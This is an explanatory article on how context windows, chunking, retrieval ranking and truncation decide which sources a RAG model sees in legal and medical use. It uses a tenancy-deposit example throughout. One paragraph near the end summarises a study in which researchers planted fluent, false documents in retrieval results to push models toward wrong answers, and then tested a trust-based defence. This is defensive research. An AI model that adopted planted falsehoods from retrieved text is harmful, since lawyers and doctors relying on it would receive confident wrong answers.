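# Retrieval-augmented generation in law and medicine: how context limits decide which sources a model sees

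## Why can a model be given only some of the sources?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for text that matches a question and copies the best matches into a language model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the term for a system that combined what a model had learned in training with a searchable external store of text. The method suits law and medicine because statutes and treatment guidelines keep changing after a model's training ends. Much of the relevant material, such as a firm's files or a hospital's records, is also private, so a general model has never learned it. Lawyers and doctors also usually want to see where an answer comes from.

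Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant of this kind how long a client has to sue a former landlord over an unreturned deposit. The firm has loaded the assistant with statutes, court decisions and its own memoranda, which together form the searchable collection, or corpus. The software has already split each document into passages of a few hundred words or less, which it indexes and retrieves as units. It ranks these passages by how well they match the lawyer's question and gives the model the top k, where k is a number such as five or fifty. Unless the system searches again, the model doesn't receive any passage ranked below k.

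A model's answer can be judged on correctness, meaning whether it is true or matches what an expert would say, and on grounding, meaning whether the passages given to the model support it. For example, a statute in the corpus may allow six years to sue, while a later amendment in another passage cuts this to four. If the model receives only the statute and answers "six years", the answer is grounded but wrong. If it instead answers "four years" because the amendment was in its training data, the answer is correct but ungrounded, and the lawyer cannot check it against the sources on the screen.

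*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in such systems to two causes: the search can miss a passage that the answer needs, or the model can misuse a passage that it has. According to the paper, questions whose answer is spread over several passages are especially prone to error, because one search may find only some of them. The deposit question is one of these. Giving the model the whole corpus would prevent missed passages, but systems seldom do this, mostly because of the number of tokens it would take.

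### The token budget

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a short word, and long words are split into several tokens. For Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens per page.

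The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle at once. It has to hold the developer's instructions, the passages and the question. It usually has to hold the answer too, because the model produces text one token at a time and each new token joins the input for the next. Whatever the other items leave over is the room for sources, so the largest possible k is:

k ≤ (window − instructions − question − reserved answer) ÷ passage length

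The result is rounded down so that no passage is cut short. A window of 4,096 tokens holds about ten pages. If the instructions and the question use 300 tokens, the developer reserves 1,000 for the answer, and each passage is 500 tokens long, then 2,796 tokens remain for sources, enough for five passages. The lawyer's assistant would have to determine the limitation period from little more than six pages of the firm's library. With a window of one million tokens and the other figures unchanged, 998,700 tokens remain, enough for 1,997 passages.

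Real budgets are tighter than this because the earlier questions and answers in a long conversation take up room, as do descriptions of the tools the model can use. So does the intermediate reasoning that current models write out before they answer. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, published on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the input, reasoning and answer in Google's Gemini 4 Argon all share one window of about a million tokens. A developer who wants the model to think at length about a hard legal question must therefore leave more than 1,000 tokens free.

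Some developers set the reserve for the answer themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts at most 922,000 as input, which leaves the 128,000 it may write. In the formula, this input limit replaces the window minus the reserved answer, leaving room for 1,843 passages.

The number of passages a model can be given depends as much on their length as on the size of the context window. Cutting the passages to 250 tokens would let eleven fit in the 4,096-token window instead of five, but could separate a rule from its exception.

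### From two thousand tokens to a million

Computation and training both limit the size of a model's context window. The transformer, the standard design for language models, compares each token with the others in its input, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Going from 4,096 tokens to a million multiplies them by about 60,000. A model trained only on texts up to a certain length may also handle longer ones badly. Engineers have eased both limits with designs that skip some of the comparisons and with ways of marking word positions that can be extended to longer inputs.

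Context windows have grown very fast since then. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had a window of about 2,000 tokens. Hamilton and colleagues give 4,000 or 16,000 tokens for its successor, GPT-3.5, and 8,000 or 32,000 for the first versions of GPT-4. They argue that windows of this size made retrieval the natural approach. By November 2025, Google's *Gemini models* page listed an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

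*The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) tracks the largest context window from 512 tokens in the original transformer of 2017 to 2,000,000 in Grok 4.20 in 2026, and fits a curve on which context windows double about every 14 months. The two endpoints alone imply doubling about every nine months, so the fitted rate is best read as a rough guide.

The table below applies the worked example's allowances to a series of OpenAI models. The allowances are 300 tokens for the instructions and question together, 1,000 for the answer, and 500 for each passage. The last row uses the model's own input cap.

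| Model | Window in tokens | Passages that fit |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 2,000 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5, smaller version | about 4,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4, first smaller version | about 8,000 | 13 |
| GPT-4, first larger version | about 32,000 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 400,000 | 797 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 1,050,000 | 1,843 |

The leading models of late 2026 tend to have context windows of about one million tokens. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same window and input cap for that model, which OpenAI released on November 17, as for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a window of one million tokens for the model of that name, released in September. The company's product page for its November successor, Fable 5.2, lists prices but no window. For Google's Gemini 4 family, AI Toolbox (2026) lists 1,048,576 tokens for the top model, Carbon, and TrustList's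 *Gemini 4 Neon* reports one million for the middle one, citing Google's documentation. The windows of Google's largest models stayed about the same size between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, and makers seem to have settled on that size for now.

### Why the limit still binds

A million tokens is about 2,500 pages, enough for a long trial bundle or a shelf of textbooks but not for a working research collection. Legal RAG Bench, a test set for legal research systems, has a corpus of 4,876 passages of up to 512 tokens each, or at most about 2.5 million tokens. If most passages are close to 512 tokens, a million-token window holds about 1,950 of them, or two in five, and even Grok 4.20's two-million-token window couldn't hold them all.

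This is a small corpus that researchers put together for testing. American courts have published millions of decisions. One million decisions of ten pages each would come to four billion tokens, enough to fill four thousand windows. PubMed, the US government's index of the biomedical literature, holds tens of millions of records. Ten million abstracts of 250 tokens each would make 2.5 billion tokens, not counting the full papers. Windows would have to grow more than a thousandfold to hold either collection. Even at the pace of the past nine years, that would take many years, and the collections keep growing too.

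When a collection does fit, the constraint is cost, because the user pays for the input again with every question. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, the same as Claude Fable 5.2, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). At that price, the input for a prompt with five 500-token passages and 300 tokens of instructions and question costs a little over two cents. Filling the whole input allowance of 922,000 tokens costs about $14.75, because the price doubles for requests above 272,000 tokens, according to TrustList. A lawyer who asks forty questions in a day would pay about 90 cents for input with the short prompts and $590 with the full ones.

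Caching narrows the price gap because a provider can keep a processed input in memory and charge less when the next question reuses it. At the prices in TrustList's entry, storing the full 922,000 tokens for half an hour would cost about $18, and each further question in that time would cost about 74 cents. That is far less than $14.75 but still about thirty times the price of the five passages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a lower rate of 20 cents per million tokens read from the cache. Caching makes the cost argument for retrieval much weaker for a firm that asks many questions about one fixed set of documents within a short time. The argument still holds when questions come one at a time or when the documents differ between clients or patients.

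A longer input also means a longer delay, because the model has to process all of it before it can write the first word. The delay would matter to a doctor with a patient in the room, though it may not to someone drafting a brief overnight.

Putting every source in the prompt costs more than retrieving a selection, but it can produce more accurate answers. Hamilton and colleagues compared the two approaches on 162 industrial safety questions with expert-validated answers, using the manuals of three machines and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. With all the manuals in every prompt, 73.1% of the answers were correct, as judged by another model against the validated answers. With retrieval by similarity of meaning, 65.4% were correct, and retrieval by keyword did worse still for both models. Including all the manuals cost 26 times as much per question, though a hospital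 might well consider a gain of about eight percentage points worth the money.

The researchers had, however, restricted the sources to those three manuals to keep the input within the models' 400,000-token context windows. The benchmark's original sources also included federal safety regulations and technical guidance. The researchers had therefore decided which documents mattered before the comparison began, and in a field like case law, choosing the documents is most of the work. The result also provides little evidence of how accurately models use inputs near a million tokens.

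### Hard limits and chosen limits

Some of the limits described so far are hard limits that no setting can raise. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a user had read that the model accepted 1,048,576 tokens, but the service rejected the request with an error stating a maximum of 131,072. The user at least sees an error like this, but gets no warning when software silently trims the input to fit before sending it.

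Developers and firms choose other limits, usually to save money or time, even though more text would fit. Most often, a developer sets one default k, the number of passages to retrieve, for all questions. A firm may also cap its costs. If it wants to stay under OpenAI's 272,000-token price threshold, it can send about 543 passages of 500 tokens, though the model could take more than three times as many.

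Model makers also choose to limit the window in their own products. In Google's Gemini app, the window depends on the subscription. According to AI Toolbox, it is 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest plan and a million on the two above it. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5 a window of 500,000 tokens in its chat product and a million in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's Projects feature, which lets users attach documents to a series of conversations, uses RAG to load only the relevant content. When a chat nears the end of its window, Claude can also summarize earlier messages to make room. A clause that the lawyer pasted in earlier may then be available to the model only as a paraphrase, although the full chat history is still stored.

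A hard limit can become a chosen one without anyone noticing. Imagine that the developer of the lawyer's assistant set k to 5 because only five passages fit in the model's 4,096-token window, then kept that setting after moving to a model with a million-token window. If the amendment that cuts six years to four ranks sixth, the lawyer gets the same wrong answer from both versions. Fixing the old version would have required shorter passages, a better ranking or a different model. The new version only needs a higher k, but the lawyer can't tell this from the answer, and neither can the developer unless someone checks what ranked just below the cutoff.

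## How are passages chosen and cut to fit?

A system can lose the amendment in the lawyer's corpus long before it applies the ranking cutoff. After splitting and indexing the documents, most systems search them by keywords, meaning or both, and often reorder the best candidates with a slower model before keeping the top k. Each step works only with what the previous one kept, so later steps can't recover a lost passage.

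### Splitting and indexing

Software has to extract a document's text before splitting it, and some content is lost in this step. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* gives the example of a textbook whose page layout left clipped phrases and stray headers in the passages. Tables are a bigger problem, because a row of doses means little without its column headings. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, a study of advice on hepatitis C, therefore turned the guideline's drug-interaction tables into lists before splitting it.

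The simplest way to split a document is by length. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) split 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus statements this way. Each passage had at most 500 tokens, with a 20% overlap, so it repeated about 100 tokens of the one before. The overlap keeps most sentences at a border whole in at least one passage, but a recommendation and an exception that starts 600 tokens later still end up in different passages.

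Other methods base their cuts on the text itself. Recursive splitting divides it at paragraph breaks, then between sentences if a paragraph is still too long. Semantic splitting starts a new passage where the topic seems to change, and structural splitting follows the document's own sections and headings. Passage length is a compromise in all of these methods. Li, Stenzel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that long passages include irrelevant detail, while short ones can leave the model with fragments.

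The index then records what each passage contains. For keyword search, it lists the passages in which each word occurs. For search by meaning, an embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Because comparing a question with millions of vectors takes time, many indexes check only the most promising ones and occasionally miss the best match. Search also can't find the latest amendment to a law if nobody has added it to the index.

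### Keywords, meaning or both

Keyword search mostly relies on a formula known as BM25, which adds up a score for each word of the question:

BM25 = Σ IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L ÷ average L)]

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, and IDF is a weight that is higher for words that are rarer in the corpus, such as a drug's name. The settings k₁ (unrelated to k, the number of passages) and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. With these settings, each repetition adds less to the score. In a passage of average length, a word counts 1.0 times its weight if it occurs once, 1.4 times if it occurs twice, and only 2.0 times if it occurs ten times.

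BM25 can't match different words for the same thing. If the amendment speaks of a "tenancy bond" and the lawyer types "deposit", that word adds nothing to the amendment's score. Search by meaning gets around this by comparing the question's vector q with each passage's vector p, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives the numerator, and dividing by the denominator corrects for the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

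However, vectors lose detail. "Give with food" and "do not give with food" tend to have similar vectors because they concern the same subject. Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026) also note in *StrucChunk* that search by meaning can miss a citation such as "Section 167", which a keyword search would find at once.

Hybrid search runs both and merges the rankings. A common way to do this, and the one that Singh and colleagues used, is reciprocal rank fusion:

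fused score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank by keywords) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank by meaning)

A passage that ranks first in the keyword search and fortieth in the search by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.0264. One that ranks tenth in both scores 2/70, or 0.0286, and moves ahead. Fusion can therefore push down a statute that only one of the two searches ranked highly.

Fusion doesn't always help overall, either. With ordinary recursive splitting, Singh and colleagues found that it raised the top-five success rate on India's Code of Criminal Procedure from 52% with search by meaning alone to 56%. On LegalBench-RAG, a benchmark of questions about contracts and privacy policies, it lowered the share of the needed text found in the top eight passages from 23.6% to 18.5%. Keyword search alone had done badly there, and fusion gave its results equal weight.

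### Reranking and the final cut

A reranker processes the question and a candidate passage together, instead of comparing separately computed vectors. This takes much longer per passage, so the reranker scores only the retriever's best candidates, often a few dozen.

*Systematic analysis of hepatotoxicity* (Bauer, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval-augmented system that scored drugs and other compounds for liver toxicity, using the titles and abstracts of about 230,000 publications. For each compound, the retriever picked the 20 publications with the highest cosine similarity, summed over three phrasings of the question. A reranker chose the best five, and the software cut each to its first 100 words, so the model read at most 500 words of literature per compound. Abstracts usually put their findings last, so this cut can remove them. The study's own abstract, cut at 100 words,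 would end in the methods, before the first result.

The model's scores still matched a reference list of liver-damaging drugs better than simple text mining did, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But this is weak evidence of how much the cut reduced accuracy, because the researchers reported no comparison with longer excerpts and their Llama 3.1 models had probably learned about many of these drugs in training.

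A reranker can also worsen retrieval. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier test on LegalBench-RAG in which a general-purpose reranker lowered the share of needed text in the top 64 passages from 61.1% to 47.5%. Such models are often trained on ordinary web searches, and legal text may be too different from that data.

The last step keeps either a fixed number of passages or as many as fit a token budget. Tarabanis and colleagues kept at most 15 passages, or up to 7,500 tokens. A token budget is harder to apply when passages vary in length. Suppose 2,796 tokens are free, as in the small window of the earlier example, and the three best passages have 1,200, 900 and 800 tokens. The first two leave room for 696 tokens. The software can drop the third passage, cut off its last 104 tokens, or skip to a shorter one further down the ranking. Cutting the third passage uses all the available space,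 but it can remove an exception, because exceptions tend to come at the end.

### Scoring a ranked list

To compare retrievers, developers use test questions for which someone has marked the relevant passages. Suppose the lawyer's question about the deposit produces this ranking, and that no other passage in the corpus is relevant:

| Rank | Passage | Relevant? |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Statute: six years to sue | Yes |
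| 2 | Memorandum on deposit insurance | No |
| 3 | Decision on when the period starts | Yes |
| 4 | Statute on the maximum deposit | No |
| 5 | Decision on unpaid rent | No |
| 6 | Amendment: four years instead of six | Yes |
| 7 | Memorandum on eviction notices | No |
| 8 | Decision on damage to a flat | No |
| 9 | Time limit for injury claims | No |
| 10 | Model letter to a landlord | No |

Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top k, and precision@k is the share of the top k that is relevant. If two of three relevant passages appear in the top 5, recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 2/5, or 0.40. If the third appears when k is raised to 10, recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 0.30.

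Neither measure takes account of the order within the top k. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does, by giving relevant passages less credit the further down they appear:

DCG@k = Σ relevance of passage i ÷ log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to k

With relevance set to 1 or 0, the passages at ranks 1 and 3 contribute 1 and 0.5, so DCG@5 is 1.5. A perfect ranking would put the three relevant passages first and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so nDCG@5 is 1.5 / 2.13 = 0.70. At k = 10, the amendment adds 0.36 to DCG, and nDCG rises to 0.87.

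With five passages, the lawyer gets the wrong time limit, even though an nDCG@5 of 0.70 would look respectable in a results table. Swapping the statute and the amendment would leave all these scores unchanged but give the model the four-year rule. Graders can reduce this problem by rating the amendment as more relevant than the other passages, if they know in advance which passage decides the matter.

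Studies also use the same name for different measures. Singh and colleagues define recall@k as the share of questions with at least one relevant section in the top k, which others call the hit rate. Under that definition, the deposit question would count as a full success.

### What a cut leaves behind

In an invented tenancy statute that the software has split by section, section 8 reads: "Subject to section 12, a landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy." Section 12 reads: "Section 8 does not apply to an abandoned tenancy, for which the period is 90 days." Section 2 defines an abandoned tenancy as one that the tenant ends without notice.

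A lawyer's client moved out on March 1 without giving notice, and the lawyer asks when the landlord must return the deposit. The model needs three passages to answer properly, but only one of them looks like an answer to the question. Section 8 shares the words "landlord", "return" and "deposit" with the question and ranks first in both kinds of search. Section 12 contains none of these words, so passages on other aspects of deposits easily outrank it. If the model receives only section 8, it will probably answer March 31, but the correct date is May 30. A careful reader could tell from the words "subject to section 12" that something is missing, but not what section 12 says.

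Real statutes are full of such links. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) describes a section of the German Civil Code that lists a buyer's remedies for defective goods largely by referring to five other sections. Elsewhere the code uses the word "consumer" without a reference to section 13, which defines it. Singh and colleagues checked 42 cross-references in the Indian criminal code and found that ordinary splitting never kept a reference together with the text it pointed to. For 41 of the 42, their own method added a 200-character summary of the other section to the passage. A summary that short would have been enough for section 12, but not for a long exception with its own conditions.

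Splitting a text can separate a rule from its exception even when the two are in adjacent sentences. In the German code, one sentence gives a minor who runs a business full power to make contracts for it, and the next excludes contracts that need a family court's approval. In one method that Prior and colleagues tried, a language model chose where to split the text, and it separated these two sentences. *LabourCrew* (2026), which describes a system for labor law, reports that ordinary splitting routinely separates rules from their provisos. Medical instructions also contain exceptions. Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, quote advice to start rinsing the nose with saline once a surgeon has removed the splints, but not during active bleeding. Such warnings often come in the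 next sentence, where a fixed-length split can cut them off.

Cutting a list into passages can separate its items from the line that introduces them. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a retrieval test on Polish and Danish statutes, splits the Polish ones at line breaks, so each list item becomes its own passage. One item in a fire-service law contains the words "makes decisions on matters arising from the service relationship", but the line above identifies who makes them. This is more dangerous when the opening line contains a negation. If a list begins "Do not give this drug to patients who", the next passage may describe the patients without the warning.

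Passages can also lose their dates, because documents tend to state them once, at the top. The guidelines that Tarabanis and colleagues used date from 2012 to 2024. Unless the software attaches the year, the model could receive two passages with conflicting advice and no sign of which is newer. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Stankovic, 2026) gives a legal example about how long financial firms in the United Arab Emirates must keep their records. The search returned a six-year rule, a vague exception for nationals and a mention of a change in 2019, and the model answered six years, with some exceptions. After the change, the period was eight years, and ten for nationals. Stankovic's remedy is to have a language model merge everything on a topic into one new passage in advance. That produced the right answer, but a lawyer would then be checking it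 against another model's rewriting of the law.

### Silent truncation

Truncation, which ignores where sentences end, does the same kind of damage. A guideline passage of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, on an antibiotic might open with the adult dose of 500 mg every eight hours, then cover meals, missed doses and side effects. The dose for patients with severe kidney disease, 250 mg once a day, might not appear until token 310. If the software cuts passages at 100 words, as in the liver study, a doctor who asks about such a patient may get an answer that is grounded in the text the model received but gives the standard dose, six times the correct daily amount.

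Text can also be cut at indexing, because every embedding model has a maximum input length and software often drops whatever exceeds it. BGE-M3, the model that Singh and colleagues used, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, but the small and popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default processes only the first 256. With that model, the antibiotic passage would stay whole in the database, but its vector would reflect nothing about kidneys. A search about kidney disease might then miss the passage, even though the language model would have received the full text if the search had retrieved it.

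Depending on its settings, software may cut text without warning. Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computers, by default trims text that is too long for an embedding model and returns an error only if the developer has turned trimming off. Software that trims a whole prompt can delete the instructions and the best-ranked passages if it cuts from the front, or the question if it cuts from the back. A developer can catch most of these cuts by counting tokens before each call and logging every passage that exceeds a limit.

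### The right clause from the wrong contract

Splitting also separates passages from the details that identify their document. A contract may name its parties on the first page and then call them "the Recipient" and "the Disclosing Party" for the next ten, so a passage from page six could belong to any of a firm's non-disclosure agreements.

*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this leads a search to the wrong document. The researchers used the four collections of LegalBench-RAG: general contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and the privacy policies of mobile apps. Each question names or describes a document, and the benchmark marks the exact words that answer the question. The researchers split the texts into non-overlapping passages of up to 500 characters and searched them by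 cosine similarity. Their main measure, document-level retrieval mismatch, is the share of the top k passages that come from a document other than the one with the answer.

In a pool of 362 documents, over 95% of the passages retrieved for questions about non-disclosure agreements came from the wrong contract. One question asked whether Evelozcity's agreement let the recipient develop similar information independently, and the search returned the heading of another company's agreement. A lawyer might not notice such errors without opening the source, because the retrieved passages were mostly the right kind of text.

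Such a figure can be partly due to retrieving more passages than the right agreement contains. The researchers tested values of k from 1 to 64, and if the right agreement yields only 20 passages, at least 44 of the top 64 must come from other documents. A shortage of passages can't explain mismatches at small k, such as the Evelozcity case.

Their remedy, summary-augmented chunking, needs only one summary of about 150 characters per document. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes the summary, and the software puts it in front of every passage from that document before computing the vectors. This roughly halved the mismatch across the settings they tried. For Evelozcity, the summary named the company, and the search found one of the two relevant clauses.

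With the summaries, the mismatch averaged 19.3% across all four collections and all values of k. This average isn't comparable with the 95%, which covers only non-disclosure agreements. The mismatch stayed especially high for those agreements and for privacy policies. Retrieval found the right document more often but didn't always find the right clause, and the top passages contained only 41.8% of the needed text on average.

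Two attempts to improve on this failed. Legal experts helped write instructions for more detailed summaries, covering the parties, duration and exclusions, but these summaries did no better overall than the generic ones. In the Evelozcity case, the search found the right contract but returned its useless opening paragraph. The researchers suspect that dense legal detail in the summary obscured the content of the passage. Giving keywords 75% of the weight in the search lowered the mismatch slightly, to 18.2%, but the share of needed text found fell to 36.6%.

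The method still looks worthwhile for a firm with many similar contracts, since it requires only one model call per document. If the developer also leaves the summaries in the prompt, each passage grows by almost a third, so fewer passages fit within the token budget. Reuter and colleagues tested only the search, on English documents, so it is unknown how much the answers would improve.

### Which way of splitting works best?

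For statutes, the best evidence supports splitting the text where the legislature divided it. Prior and colleagues compared 21 ways of indexing the German Civil Code on 525 questions based on those of laypeople. In one, which is very close to the lawyer's question, a tenant who had left her flat in Frankfurt asked how long she could claim her deposit and sue for it. The answer depends on two sections, one on limitation and one on deposits after a change of landlord.

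Splitting by subsection gave the best recall@10, 0.47, which means that on average more than half of the needed sections were missing from the top ten results. Splitting by section did about as well, at 0.46. Fixed-length windows and borders chosen by a language model did worst. Indexing with the model-chosen borders also took more than nine hours, against 51 seconds for whole sections. The scoring slightly favored splitting by section or subsection, because it counted whole sections as right or wrong.

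Singh and colleagues report larger gains from keeping sections whole and adding their chapter headings and cross-references. On the Indian criminal code, recall@5 rose from 0.56 to 0.80. This result is hard to trust because their paper leaves blank the figure for how often an independent law graduate agreed with the answer key. On LegalBench-RAG, which other people annotated, the share of the needed text that appeared in the top eight passages rose from 23.6% to 48.2%, but precision fell from 3.9% to 2.1%. Retrieving twice as much needed text at about half the precision means that the eight passages contained nearly four times as much text in all. With an equal token budget, the advantage would be smaller and might disappear.

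Broader comparisons give more mixed results. In *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) tested 36 ways of splitting documents in six fields. Groups of paragraphs did best overall, with an nDCG@5 of 0.46, against 0.24 for fixed-length pieces. But the fixed-length pieces were only 100 characters long, barely a sentence, which made them a weaker baseline than a sensible developer would use. Paragraph groups also did best in law, but passages of 50 to 200 tokens did best in health.

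In other studies, simple methods perform well. In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026), splitting by paragraph beat semantic splitting on average with four embedding models. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found fixed-length splitting competitive with more complex methods and much faster. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the benefits of semantic splitting varied by task and appeared mainly in artificial test documents stitched together from unrelated texts.

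In medicine, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues also checked the answers. They gave four systems 30 common questions from patients recovering from nose surgery. The systems differed only in how they split the source text, and all used Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, with k = 5. Two doctors rated 15 of the 30 answers fully accurate when the text was split where the topic changed and each passage had a short generated heading, compared with 4 for the basic method. Recall rose from 0.40 to 0.88 and precision from 0.17 to 0.50.

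The differences are large, but the sample is small and the comparison is uneven. The topic-based passages could be 500 words long, while the paper's main description of the basic method limits passages to about 1,000 characters, or about 170 words. Five topic-based passages could hold about three times as much text as five basic ones, so part of the improvement may have come from giving the model more to read.

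## How does the number of passages change the answer?

For the deposit question, raising k from 5 to 10 would give the model the amendment and four passages that don't help. One of these, on injury claims, contains a time limit that the model could mistake for the right one. A larger k makes the needed evidence more likely to reach the model, but the added passages often make the model less likely to use that evidence properly.

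### A formula for the trade-off

A simple formula combines the two effects:

P(correct) = R(k) × u(k) + (1 − R(k)) × g

R(k) is the chance that the top k passages contain all the evidence a question needs. If they do, the model answers correctly with probability u(k). If they don't, the model can still be right because of its training or by luck, with probability g. As k grows, R(k) can rise but never fall, since the longer list contains everything in the shorter one. The table uses illustrative figures, with g = 0.30.

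| k | R(k) | u(k) | Right with the evidence | Right without it | P(correct) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.74 |

Going from 10 passages to 50 brings in the evidence for another 8% of questions, yet accuracy drops by four percentage points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

change in P = (gain in R) × (new u − g) − (old R) × (loss in u)

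The gain is 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.04 and the loss is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. The extra evidence helps with only 8% of the questions, but the drop in u affects the 80% for which the model already had the evidence it needed. The result can reverse with a model that handles long prompts better. In this example, 50 passages would beat 10 if u(50) were above about 0.85.

The formula simplifies by treating g as constant. With five passages, g for the deposit question is probably close to zero, since the model is given a six-year statute and no sign of an amendment. If misleading passages lowered g to 0.10 at every k, accuracy would be 0.61 at k = 3, 0.74 at k = 10 and 0.72 at k = 50, so too small a k would reduce accuracy more than before.

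The formula also counts every correct answer equally, whether or not it is grounded. In the table, about a sixth of correct answers are reached without the evidence at k = 3, and only a thirteenth at k = 10.

### Questions that need several passages

Suppose a question needs four passages, and the search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. Average recall is 90%, but the search finds all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). To find all four 90% of the time, it would need about a 97.4% chance of finding each one.

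Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, helps more with questions that need several passages than with questions that need only one. Suppose raising k from 5 to 20 lifts the chance of finding any given passage from 80% to 95%, a gain of 15 percentage points. For a question that needs four passages, the chance of finding all four rises from 41% to 81%, assuming each is found independently.

In practice, the chances of finding each passage are seldom independent. Passages that share the question's vocabulary tend to turn up together, which makes a complete set more likely than the product of the individual chances. But one passage can be much harder to find than the rest, like the section on abandoned tenancies that shares no key word with the question about returning a deposit. The chance of a complete set can't be higher than the chance of finding that passage.

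### Distractors

A distractor is a passage that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it, or that points to a wrong answer. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested how distractors affect three models of the time, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. Each model received one passage with the right answer and a growing number of passages without it, drawn either at random or from the results of one of three retrievers.

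Accuracy generally fell as the number of wrong passages grew. Wrong passages from better retrievers did more harm, presumably because they looked more like answers. Random passages had little effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy, but retrieved ones lowered it. Adding passages also lengthens the prompt, which could itself reduce accuracy. But equal numbers of random and retrieved passages take up about the same room, so length probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

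In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of passages while keeping the prompt length fixed. They used MuSiQue, a test set in which each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four of these contain the information needed, and the rest are distractors on related topics. They removed distractors in steps, leaving 15, 10 and 8 paragraphs and finally only the needed ones. At each step, they extended the remaining paragraphs with neighboring text from the same articles, which kept the prompt the same length and the evidence in about the same place.

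Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored 5% to 10% better on average with fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in their smaller versions. Qwen2 did about equally well at every setting. When the distractors were random Wikipedia paragraphs, the large models improved as the number of documents grew. The distractors' similarity to the question therefore seems to hurt performance more than the number of documents does. A weakness of the design is that the kind of distraction changed along with the number of documents. More text from a relevant article may be less confusing than text from a different article on a similar topic.

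Stronger models also struggle when a distractor contains a plausible falsehood. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) took 300 questions from each of three test sets and, for half of them, planted fluent documents that supported a wrong answer. With ordinary retrieval of five documents (k = 5), OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 53% of the questions from one set, TriviaQA. The researchers' system, which uses feedback on some documents to estimate how far to trust the others, raised this to 85% with the same model and k. The share of factual documents in the top five rose from 49% to 92%.

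Part of this gain may come from the trust scores, which the system also shows to the model. The simulated feedback covered 30% of the documents, probably more than most firms could collect. Still, the superseded statute in the deposit example closely resembles these planted documents because it is also fluent, on topic and wrong.

### Position in the prompt

A model can also answer differently when the same passages are in a different order. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which answered the question. They changed only that passage's position in the list, so neither the other passages nor the input's length could explain a change in accuracy. They used 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and passages of at most 100 tokens.

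Accuracy was usually highest when the right passage came first or last, and much lower when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given none. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst place, it did worse than with no passages. A version of the model with a context window four times as large scored almost the same on prompts that fit in both windows.

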